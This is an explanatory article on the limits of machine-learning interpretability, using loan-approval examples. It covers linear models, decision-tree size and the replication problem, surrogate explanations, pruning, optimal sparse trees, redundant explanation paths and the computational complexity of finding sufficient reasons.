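# Limits of interpretability as models grow: features, interactions, and explanations of text, images and sequences

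## Features, models and what it means to understand a model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model arrives at its predictions. The model is a formula or set of rules that a computer fits to past examples and then uses to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumor, or which word comes next. Researchers often distinguish models that people can understand by reading them from "black boxes", such as large neural networks, whose workings are too complicated to follow. This distinction is not always clear, because people may be able to read a model's rules without understanding what the model does. If a bank published every rule in its lending model, its customers might still be unable to say how it treats them, because the rules are too numerous or refer to quantities that mean nothing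 to people outside the bank.

### Features and two simple models

A feature is one input quantity that a model uses, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a word in an email. Features are easiest to handle in tabular data, where each column keeps the same meaning in every row. In a lender's table, for example, each row is an applicant and the columns hold attributes such as income and debts. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), a survey of visual tools for inspecting models, notes that such columns usually have meanings people understand, such as age, race and income, and that these meanings help a good deal in interpreting the models.

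A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, w₁ to wₚ the weights and b a constant. Suppose a lender takes income minus debts, both in thousands of dollars, adds 10 points if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot), and approves any score of 35 or more. An applicant who earns $48,000, owes $15,000 and has a guarantor scores 48 − 15 + 10 = 43 and gets the loan. Without the guarantor, the score is 33 and the lender refuses. Real lenders use similar models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression, the version of a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and cites interpretability as a reason.

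A decision tree has one question about a feature at each node. The answer determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the branch holds the prediction. A small tree for the same lender might have three questions:

1. Does the applicant earn at least $40,000 a year? If not, refuse. If so, go to question 2.
2. Does the applicant owe less than $10,000? If so, approve. If not, go to question 3.
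3. Does the applicant have a guarantor? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

The applicant with the $48,000 income answers yes, no and yes, and gets the loan. In the linear model a guarantor adds 10 points for everybody, but here a guarantor makes a difference only to people who earn at least $40,000 and owe at least $10,000. This is a feature interaction, a part of the prediction that depends on a combination of features. In practice a learning algorithm chooses the questions. It searches for the feature and threshold that best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, splits them there, and repeats the search within each group.

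### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He distinguished three properties that a "transparent" model might have.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this for the loan tree in seconds. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that people's standards can differ by only several orders of magnitude. He also points out that a single prediction can be easy to work out even when the whole tree is hard to take in. If every branch is ten questions deep, the tree contains 1,023 questions, but each applicant answers only ten of them.

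Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp on its own, as "owes less than $10,000" does. Lipton advises caution even about the weights of a linear model, which seem to qualify because each looks like the strength of the link between a feature and the outcome. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine, so without those features vaccination partly stands in for being vulnerable.

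Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, but they have no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. The guarantee is useful if a computer will retrain the model unattended. It does little to help someone understand the trained model, because a linear model with ten thousand weights can be algorithmically transparent and still have far too many weights for a person to follow.

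Lipton's best-known conclusion from these definitions is that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not "intrinsically interpretable". A linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of if-then rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function. One with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has eleven adjustable numbers. Someone with a calculator could work through them all in a few minutes, but nobody could work through a decision tree's 1,023 questions that quickly.

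The claim therefore holds for simulatability if we count the whole model, but the big tree still needs only ten answers for a single applicant. The tree also remains more decomposable than the network as long as its questions are readable, because the network's intermediate units have no obvious names. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which definition they mean.

Recent work tends to agree with him about size. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) notes that linear models can be hard to understand when they have many features, and trees when their structure is complex. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) treats trees as interpretable when their designers limit the depth and the number of features and nodes. Other authors still assign the properties to whole families of models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa,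 Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables, lists decision trees under simulatability, linear models under decomposability, and the nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, under algorithmic transparency. This is a reasonable guide to what each family offers at its best, but a tree is simulatable only while it stays small.

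### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

People can directly read the models discussed so far. Post hoc explanations are produced after training, usually because the model itself is unreadable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes the two approaches, but not sharply. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models (those with few nonzero weights), if he used it at all. A regression with hundreds of features would not qualify, though a person can still interpret its individual weights.

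Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behavior across all inputs. In the loan tree, an applicant's path is a local explanation and the whole tree is a global one. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that a refused applicant may want to strengthen the next application or contest a mistaken premise. The reasons behind that one decision may be enough for this. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender ever refuses high earners without debts needs the whole tree.

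Many post hoc methods rely on a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, either everywhere or near one input, and that people read in its place. The best-known local version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME generates variations on the input in question, records the complex model's prediction for each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. The general aim is to choose the surrogate g that minimizes

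L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, πₓ measures closeness to the input x, L is the disagreement between f and g in that neighborhood, and Ω is the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. The two terms pull against each other, since a simpler surrogate usually misses more of what the original does. The same tension affects surrogates for a whole model, according to ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. It suggests measuring the quality of the imitation with R², the share of the variation in the original's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

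However, a high score of this sort is not quite what we want from an explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take this to mean matching the model's actual reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

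Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, shows that a surrogate can agree with a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader may not know which cases those are. Even a surrogate that reproduces the predictions almost perfectly can use different features. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because these features correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race, but that rule would be a false explanation of a defendant's prediction.

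Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly, at least where the stakes are high. Her case is very strong for something like the loan tree, because the path through the tree is the computation and so explains the decision exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of the general principle. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and cite attention, a mechanism in language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend grading faithfulness by degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

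### Two ways for understanding to fail

The loan tree is easy to understand because it is short and its questions are about familiar things. A tree can have either of these properties without the other.

Suppose first that the lender replaces the three-question tree with one of 3,000 questions, each as plain as the original three. Every part still has a clear meaning, and a refused applicant can still look up the relevant path. But nobody can hold the whole tree in mind, so the model is still decomposable but no longer simulatable. A tree can become this hard to follow even when the underlying rule is simple, such as approving anyone whose income exceeds their debts. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold, so it has to approximate that diagonal boundary with many small steps. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the same boundary,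 y = x, as its example, and describes the resulting if-then rules as no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network. If the data included a column for income minus debts, the tree would need only one question.

If we replace the column names in the three-question tree with codes, its first question becomes "Is feature 17 at least 0.42?" Anyone with the applicant's file can still work out the prediction in seconds, but they cannot say what the prediction is based on or whether it is sensible. In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rule out this combination because they arrange his three properties as nested levels and require that a person be able to reason about a simulatable model as well as calculate with it. Lipton's looser definition is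 more useful here because it treats simulatability and decomposability separately.

Features can confuse people even when they are described in ordinary language. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with child welfare screeners, who saw a risk score from 1 to 20 along with the contributions of individual features. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 features, which people had selected by hand and described in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features themselves rather than from the model's size. One feature was described as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, seemed to the screeners unrelated to the risk of abuse. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis codes, likewise argues that even a linear regression is hard to interpret if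 its inputs lack clear meaning.

Decision trees become hard to understand when they grow too large, but images, text and sequences are difficult because their individual parts lack meaning. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast tabular data, where each feature is meaningful, with "raw" data such as images, sound files and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own. Lipton, however, had written that the raw inputs of neural networks are at least "intuitively meaningful". Both descriptions are partly right. Everyone knows what the brightness of a pixel is, but can learn almost nothing from it about whether the picture shows a cat.

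The two problems can also make each other worse, as Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*. They trained ordinary decision trees to detect whether the pattern TATA occurred anywhere in a DNA sequence, using the letter at each position as a feature. A question such as "Is there a T at position 37?" is clear but helps very little in detecting the pattern. The trees had to grow deep to fit the training examples, memorizing letters position by position, and did poorly on sequences they had not seen.

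## Why decision trees become too large to follow

The number of questions in a decision tree can double with every level, because each question has two answers and each answer can lead to another question. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 questions. At depth 4, it has 16 leaves and 15 questions, which fit on a sheet of paper. At depth 20, it has 1,048,576 leaves, although each applicant still answers at most twenty questions.

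A tree's depth limits its size but doesn't determine it, because trees rarely fill every level. If every leaf has to hold at least one training row, a tree trained on 10,000 rows can have at most 10,000 leaves. A lopsided tree, in which one answer to each question leads straight to a leaf, can be twenty levels deep with only 21 leaves.

### One path or the whole tree

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. Newer papers measure the two separately. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a tree's global complexity by its depth, number of nodes and number of leaves, and notes that its local complexity cannot exceed its depth. The number of leaves matters most here because each leaf corresponds to one if-then rule.

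Path length and leaf count can move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) compares several methods with CART, the standard tree-learning algorithm since 1984. CART's trees averaged 3.42 questions per path and 10.3 leaves. The paper's own method allows more than two branches at a node. With one setting, its trees averaged only 2.94 questions per path but had 18.3 leaves, and they were slightly more accurate than CART's (0.835 against 0.822). The paper cautions that neither path length nor leaf count alone establishes that a person can interpret a tree.

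Whether a reader needs one path or the whole tree depends on the purpose. The path is enough to check that a lender applied its rules correctly to one applicant. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs to see more, because the easiest route to approval may run through branches outside their own path. Regulators who want to know whether the lender treats two groups alike have to compare all the paths that members of either group can take. A developer looking for mistakes has to read the whole tree, since a mistake may be in a leaf that few past applicants reached.

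A computer can do some of this work. For example, a program can check every leaf almost instantly to find out whether the tree ever refuses high earners without debts. However, somebody has to think of the question first, and people often read a model to find problems they had not thought of.

### A short rule that needs a large tree

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job (A) and savings (B), or a guarantor (C) and collateral (D). The rule is "(A and B) or (C and D)". As a tree it looks like this:

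1. Does the applicant have A? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 5.
2. Does the applicant have B? If so, approve. If not, go to question 3.
3. Does the applicant have C? If so, go to question 4. If not, refuse.
4. Does the applicant have D? If so, approve. If not, refuse.
5. Does the applicant have C? If so, go to question 6. If not, refuse.
6. Does the applicant have D? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

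The rule mentions four features, but the tree has six questions because questions 5 and 6 repeat questions 3 and 4. An applicant can fail the requirement for both A and B in two ways, by lacking A or by having A but lacking B. These lead to different branches of the tree, so the questions about C and D have to appear in both.

Every further pair doubles the repetition. If T(k) is the number of tests for k pairs, then a new pair at the top adds two tests and needs two copies of the old tree below it:

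T(k) = 2 + 2·T(k − 1), with T(0) = 0, which gives T(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2

Three pairs need 14 tests and ten pairs need 2,046, although the rule for ten pairs still fits on one line.

Reordering the tests cannot prevent this growth. With k pairs, there are 2^k kinds of applicant who have exactly one feature from each pair, and none of them qualifies under the rule. Suppose two of these kinds ended at the same leaf. They must differ on some pair, where one has only feature A and the other has only feature B. Since both followed the same path, that path cannot test A or B. An applicant who has both A and B, and otherwise matches either kind, would then reach the same leaf and be wrongly refused, because having both features of a pair is enough to qualify. Each kind therefore needs its own leaf, so any correct tree has at least 2^k leaves. For ten pairs, that is at least 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests.

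Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* (1989), named this the replication problem. In her example, a rule holds if two features are both true or if three others are all true, and the smallest tree for it needs eight tests for five features. She also pointed out that replication makes the rule harder to learn. The training examples that satisfy "C and D" are split among the copies, so the algorithm has to learn the same condition several times, each from fewer examples. It may then choose a wrong test or stop too early.

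### The same twenty features in four rules

The table below suggests that the number of features does not by itself explain why trees become large. Each rule uses the same twenty yes-or-no features, and the longest path in each tree has twenty questions.

| Rule for approval | Tests in the tree |
|---|---|
| All 20 features are true | 20 |
| Both features are true in at least one of ten pairs | 2,046 |
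| At least 11 of the 20 features are true | 352,715 |
| An odd number of features is true | 1,048,575 |

The rule in the last row is called parity. A stairwell lamp follows it if flipping any one of its several switches always changes whether the lamp is on. The lamp's state depends on the position of every switch, so no path in the tree can stop early. With n features, the tree needs 2^n leaves, one for each combination. Parity is also hard to learn from examples because an algorithm that looks for the best single question has no basis for choosing one. As Pagallo notes, no single feature correlates with the answer when all combinations are equally common.

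A linear model can easily represent the rule in the third row by giving each feature a weight of 1 and approving any score of at least 11. The tree can keep a running total only by having a separate branch for each way of reaching it.

Adding ordinary numbers also makes trees large. Suppose a tree has to predict the combined income of two applicants to within $5,000, and each earns between nothing and $100,000. Each leaf predicts one number for a whole rectangle of possible incomes, so the true sum can vary by at most $10,000 within that rectangle. The rectangle's area can then be at most that of a square $5,000 on each side, so the tree needs at least 400 leaves. To be accurate to within $1,000, it needs at least 10,000. The tree has to approximate the sum in small steps, as with the diagonal boundary between income and debts, whereas a linear model just adds the two incomes.

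The size of the tree therefore depends mostly on how the features combine and whether a tree suits that combination. Trees stay small for rules in which one answer decides the outcome or makes other features irrelevant, but they grow large when a rule requires counting, adding or repeating the same check in several places.

### Trees trained on real data

In practice nobody knows the true rule, and a tree can be larger than necessary because of how the algorithm searches. CART is a greedy algorithm, which means it chooses the best question for the current node and never revises that choice. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that this can in theory produce trees arbitrarily larger than the smallest ones that do the same job.

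In one experiment, the data were generated from known trees with eight leaves. Given more than 1,000 examples, CART predicted perfectly but used 11 leaves. When the number of features increased while the true tree stayed at the same depth, CART added more unnecessary splits. Extra features can therefore enlarge a learned tree even though they don't by themselves require a larger one. In the experiments of *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026), which used a different greedy method, trees grew only mildly as features were added, and for one lopsided target they stayed close to the true eight leaves.

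Tree size varies widely across real tables. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an average CART tree size of about 166 for Blood Transfusion, a table of blood donors, but only 3 for the Wisconsin Breast Cancer table, which has more features. A size of 3 presumably means one question and two leaves. An algorithm that searches for optimal trees produced a tree of size 24 for the blood donors. This suggests that much of CART's tree may have been avoidable, though size alone doesn't show whether the smaller tree predicts equally well.

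More training data usually makes trees larger, and researchers have disagreed about whether the growth is worthwhile. In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991), Catlett doubled the training data in ten domains. The trees grew by roughly 30% to 90%, even after pruning removed branches that seemed useless, and their error rates fell in every domain. For positions in the board game Othello, the error rate fell from 20.8% to 16.8%. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) reports that, across 19 datasets, trees often grew in proportion to the data without any significant gain in accuracy. Randomly discarding training rows often gave a much smaller tree that was just as accurate.

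Van der Linden and colleagues looked at three much larger tables, two of them with over half a million rows. CART kept improving with more data, which contradicts the 1997 finding, but its largest trees had tens of thousands of nodes. On Electricity, the smallest of the three tables, CART needed over a hundred leaves to match an optimal tree with eight when both learned from 10,000 rows. Some of the growth on large tables evidently captures real patterns, but much of it comes from poor splits near the top of the tree.

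### Pruning

In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) wrote that accurate and efficient trees were often so complex that experts could not understand them. He doubted that such trees should count as knowledge, however well they worked, and compared four ways of simplifying them.

Most algorithms now grow a large tree and then prune it. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the two main pruning operations. Subtree replacement swaps a question and everything below it for a leaf with the most common outcome among the training examples that reached that question. For example, if nearly everyone who reached the guarantor question in the loan tree repaid, the algorithm could replace the question with "approve". Subtree raising removes a question and one of its branches, and moves the other branch up.

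A computer can efficiently find the best set of replacements, but finding the best set of raising operations is NP-complete, so we should not expect an algorithm that is fast in every case. Even so, when Harviainen and colleagues worked out the best possible trade-offs between tree size and errors on some standard benchmark data, the usual shortcuts came close to them.

Pruning works well on branches that fit accidents of the training data, but it cannot shrink a tree without losing accuracy when the rule itself requires a large tree. In the tree for ten pairs, every leaf gives the right answer for some combination of features, so removing any question would introduce errors if all combinations occur. When Catlett pruned trees beyond the point that accuracy justified, they did significantly worse in nine of his ten domains. They were still better than trees of the same size grown from a small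 sample, so it helps to use all the data even if the final tree has to be small.

### Depth limits

A simpler remedy is to limit the tree's depth. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024) chose a limit of four, partly because a tree of that depth fits on an A4 page. They compared CART trees limited to depth 4 with ones allowed to reach depth 20, on a benchmark of 23 tables.

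The shallow trees did better on both of the paper's measures. On leaf accuracy, which is the accuracy in a tree's worst leaf, they led by about 21 percentage points on tables with some categorical features and 24 points on purely numerical ones. They led by 1.7 and 1.6 points, respectively, on the accuracy of a hybrid in which a separate black-box model in each leaf makes the final prediction. Nemecek and colleagues report only that the length of the deeper trees' explanations went well above the range of five to nine that they take as the limit of human understanding.

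This is only limited evidence for shallow trees, because neither measure is the ordinary accuracy of the tree. A deep tree can have one very inaccurate leaf, with only a few training examples in it, and still predict well overall. The gaps in leaf accuracy also varied widely between tables, with standard deviations above 20 points. And these were early tests in which CART did not use cost-complexity pruning, a standard method that removes branches that improve accuracy too little for their size. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that someone who reads a single leaf as a rule is more likely to be misled by a deep tree than by a shallow one.

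Shallow trees can mislead in this way too. One of the paper's own trees predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. It has a leaf for people under 23 with up to three prior counts, and it predicts that they will reoffend. This rule is short and easy to remember, but it was right for only 60% of such defendants in the test data.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy across 109 real tables. CART without a depth limit was the most accurate method on average, but it was only marginally better than optimal trees of depth five at most, and its trees were five times larger. On many tables, then, a depth limit reduces accuracy only slightly if the algorithm chooses its questions well. On others, the limit makes good predictions impossible. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) limits trees to depth three on a dataset of handwritten digits, where their accuracy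 was about 60%. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, so it can never predict at least two of the ten digits.

### Optimal sparse trees

Instead of growing a tree greedily and cutting it back, an algorithm can search for the best small tree directly. GOSDT, which *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) introduced, is a well-known example. Rudin and colleagues give the general aim as choosing the tree f that minimizes

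average loss(f) + C × number of leaves(f)

where the loss measures errors on the training data and C is the price of a leaf. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and C is 0.01, then an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. On Monk 2, a small classic test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with nine.

Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART's on real datasets when both had the same depth limit. The difference was 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. In their synthetic tests with a true tree of depth three, CART leveled off at about 98% accuracy after roughly 1,000 examples, even with a depth limit of four. Extra data also eventually stopped helping depth-limited CART on the large real datasets, because it only strengthened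 the evidence for the splits CART was already choosing.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses such results to revise Breiman's well-known assessment of decision trees. Breiman, who co-invented CART, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability but considered them only good, not great, predictors. The paper argues that he was judging CART rather than trees in general, and that algorithms can now find sparse, accurate trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

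Finding an optimal tree of a given size is NP-hard, and the running time rises steeply with depth and the number of features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical range at thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features. The program that van der Linden and colleagues used can handle a million examples with 50 such features in minutes at depth four, but it took more than two hours with 100,000 examples and 300 features. Van der Linden and colleagues limited each numerical feature to ten thresholds to make the search manageable.

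More computing power would relax those limits, but an optimal tree for ten pairs would still need at least 1,023 tests. If the penalty for each leaf is high enough to keep the tree readable, the tree will leave out part of the rule. Breiman's "A+" is fair for problems that have a small accurate tree, and an optimizer is the best way to find out whether a given problem has one.

### Rules and richer questions

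The alternative is to drop the restriction that caused the repetition. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, turned each path into a separate if-then rule, removed conditions that did not help, and then refined the rules as a set. The resulting rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. For the ten pairs, the many paths that lead to approval would reduce to ten rules, because an applicant who has C and D, for example, is approved even after failing the tests for earlier pairs. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives an exact version of this idea, an algorithm that rewrites any tree as a minimal list of conditions joined by "or".

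Learning rules directly can reduce complexity even more. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) reports complexity scores, averaged over ten datasets, of 31 for the rule learner RIPPER, 229 for CART and 1,069 for C4.5, Quinlan's later tree algorithm. Rules do not help with parity, however, because every rule would have to test every feature, and twenty features would need 524,288 rules.

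Another option is to keep the tree but let each question involve several features. If "Does the applicant have both A and B?" counts as one question, the tree for ten pairs has ten questions. Pagallo's algorithm, FRINGE, finds such combinations automatically. It grows an ordinary tree, combines the last two questions before each positive leaf into a new feature, and grows another tree with the new features available. For one target rule with ten "and" conditions, the final tree had ten questions, one for each condition. FRINGE also solved parity for four features, but it made little progress on parity for five features or on a majority vote among eleven.

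Later methods allow still more general questions. The algorithm in *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) can split the data along slanted or curved boundaries, and on synthetic data it produced smaller and more accurate trees than CART. *Literati* (2026) replaces the single threshold at each node with a more flexible function. For the same accuracy on the training data, this reduced the tree from 35 leaves to 25 on one table and from 40 to 20 on another. Restricting the questions can make trees larger. In *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, a tree could choose between simple and complex questions at each node. A stricter test that favored simple questions increased the tree's average size on breast cancer data from 4.7 nodes to 7.0 and slightly lowered its accuracy.

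The number of nodes is a poor guide to a tree's readability when its questions can be complicated. For example, any neural network that approves or rejects applicants can be written as a tree with one question, "Does the network approve this applicant?" A combined question makes a tree easier to follow only if the combination means something to the reader, as in "Do the applicant's debts exceed their income?" A weighted sum of nine unrelated columns saves just as many nodes, but the reader has to make sense of the sum.

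## Why a path through a tree is often not the shortest explanation

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue that the path to a leaf determines the prediction but often includes features that make no difference given the rest of the path. People usually defend large decision trees by saying that the path explains each prediction, however large the rest of the tree is. The paper notes that researchers have called trees interpretable for this reason for at least two decades.

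### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever the other features are. The three-question loan tree shows how this can differ from a path. The lender refuses anyone who earns less than $40,000 and approves the rest if they owe less than $10,000 or have a guarantor. An applicant who earns $48,000, owes $15,000 and has a guarantor has a path with three answers, about income, debts and the guarantor, but the answers about income and the guarantor are enough to guarantee approval.

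However, this applicant's debts make no difference. If they were below $10,000, the lender would approve the loan one question earlier. Anyone who earns at least $40,000 and has a guarantor gets the loan, so income and guarantor together are a sufficient reason. This reason is also irreducible, meaning that it is no longer sufficient if we drop either feature. The full path could mislead the applicant, because it lists "owes at least $10,000" as one of three conditions for approval.

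Strictly speaking, a sufficient reason fixes each feature at its exact value, such as an income of $48,000. Izza and colleagues prefer to keep the conditions from the path, such as "at least $40,000", because these cover everyone who follows the same path.

### How much of a path can be unnecessary

Izza and colleagues prove that this redundancy has no limit. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of twenty conditions. Whichever condition the tree tests first, a yes leads to approval and a no leaves the same problem with nineteen conditions. The tree must therefore have a path with nineteen noes followed by a yes. For an applicant on that path, meeting the last condition is a sufficient reason for approval by itself, so the path is twenty times as long as it needs to be. This ratio grows with the number of conditions.

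Better training would not help, because this tree has only twenty tests and no correct tree for the rule can have fewer. Large trees do not always have redundant paths. The parity tree for twenty features has over a million tests, but every test on each path is needed because changing any single feature always changes the answer.

To see how common redundancy is in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with IAI, a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and ITI, an older algorithm. They limited IAI's trees to a depth of six and pruned ITI's. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary feature. The share varied widely between datasets. In IAI's trees, it was 86% for car evaluations and zero for handwritten digits.

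The redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures count every combination of feature values equally, so they don't measure how many real applicants would get an explanation with unnecessary parts. Depending on the tree, an average of 16% to 65% of the features on a redundant path were unnecessary. The low end is about one feature on a path with six.

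The reduction can be much larger in deep trees. On a table of thyroid patients, ITI produced a tree 48 levels deep. One path had a length of 40, but its irreducible reasons contained only five or six features. On a table of traffic accidents, a path of length 48 was reduced to nine features. Some of this reduction may occur because ITI's paths can test the same feature several times.

Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees with redundant paths, taken from textbooks, surveys and research papers. One, from the first chapter of the book that introduced CART, has two redundant paths out of four. The list shows that experts overlook redundancy even in tiny examples, although it is not a random sample of published trees.

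Optimal sparse trees also have redundant paths. On the Monk 2 problem, GOSDT's tree is much smaller than CART's, but 55% of its paths are redundant, compared with 62% of CART's. In an optimal tree for tic-tac-toe, one path tests whether each of five squares contains an X, although the results for the two right-hand corners are enough to guarantee the prediction. These optimizers minimize errors and the number of leaves, so they can keep a test that is unnecessary for explaining one prediction if removing it would make other predictions wrong.

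In one optimal decision tree for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes includes a test for juvenile crimes. The tree would make the same prediction if the defendant had committed juvenile crimes, so a judge who read the path might spend time on a part of the record that had no effect on the prediction.

### Removing the unnecessary tests

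A simple procedure turns any path into an irreducible reason. A program starts with all the features on the path and frees them one at a time, letting each take any value. After freeing a feature, it checks whether the applicant could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. If so, it puts the feature back; otherwise, it leaves the feature out for good.

In the loan example, the program keeps income because the applicant could be refused if income were allowed to vary. It drops debts because everyone with that income and a guarantor is approved. It keeps the guarantor because debts can now exceed $10,000, so an applicant without a guarantor could be refused. The remaining explanation is income and guarantor.

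The time needed to remove redundancy grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. In the experiments, removal took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for IAI, whereas training took 70 seconds. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) applies the same procedure to trees that predict numbers. The user chooses how much a prediction may change before it counts as different.

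These results show that a path is not always a concise explanation. Izza and colleagues go further and conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means concise explanations. But anyone can check a path by answering its questions in order. To check the shorter reason, that income and guarantor are enough, a person has to make sure that no one with those two features could reach any leaf where the lender refuses. This is easy with four leaves, but with 10,000 most people would have to trust the program.

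### The smallest reason

An irreducible reason is not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has both a steady job and savings. If the tree checks for the job and the savings first, an applicant with all three is approved after two checks. Neither answer is redundant, because if either were dropped, the outcome would depend on the guarantor. Yet the guarantor alone is also a sufficient reason, and it does not appear on the path.

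Izza and colleagues ignore reasons of this kind on the grounds that they offer little insight into why the tree gave its prediction to everyone on that path. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what the tree did, but an applicant who wants the simplest guarantee of approval may well prefer the smaller reason.

Finding the smallest reason is much harder than finding an irreducible one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge again and no path may test the same feature twice. The proof in their appendix also covers ordinary decision trees.

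The proof uses a puzzle about towns connected by one-way roads, with no way to drive in a circle. The goal is to place depots in as few towns as possible so that every town either has a depot or can be reached directly from a town that has one. Barceló and colleagues turn any such map into a decision tree with one yes-or-no feature per town. They arrange the tests so that, for an input with every feature present, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when putting depots in the corresponding towns would leave every town with a depot or a direct road from one. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient reason would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is known to be NP-complete.

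### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Barceló and colleagues examined whether common beliefs about interpretability match how hard explanations are to compute. They compared decision diagrams, perceptrons (linear models with a yes-or-no output) and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no features. The table gives their results for four questions about a prediction.

| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
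|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs would the model approve? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

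"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually cope with large models. The other entries describe problems for which nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case:

- **NP-complete:** a proposed solution is easy to check, but finding one may require a huge search.
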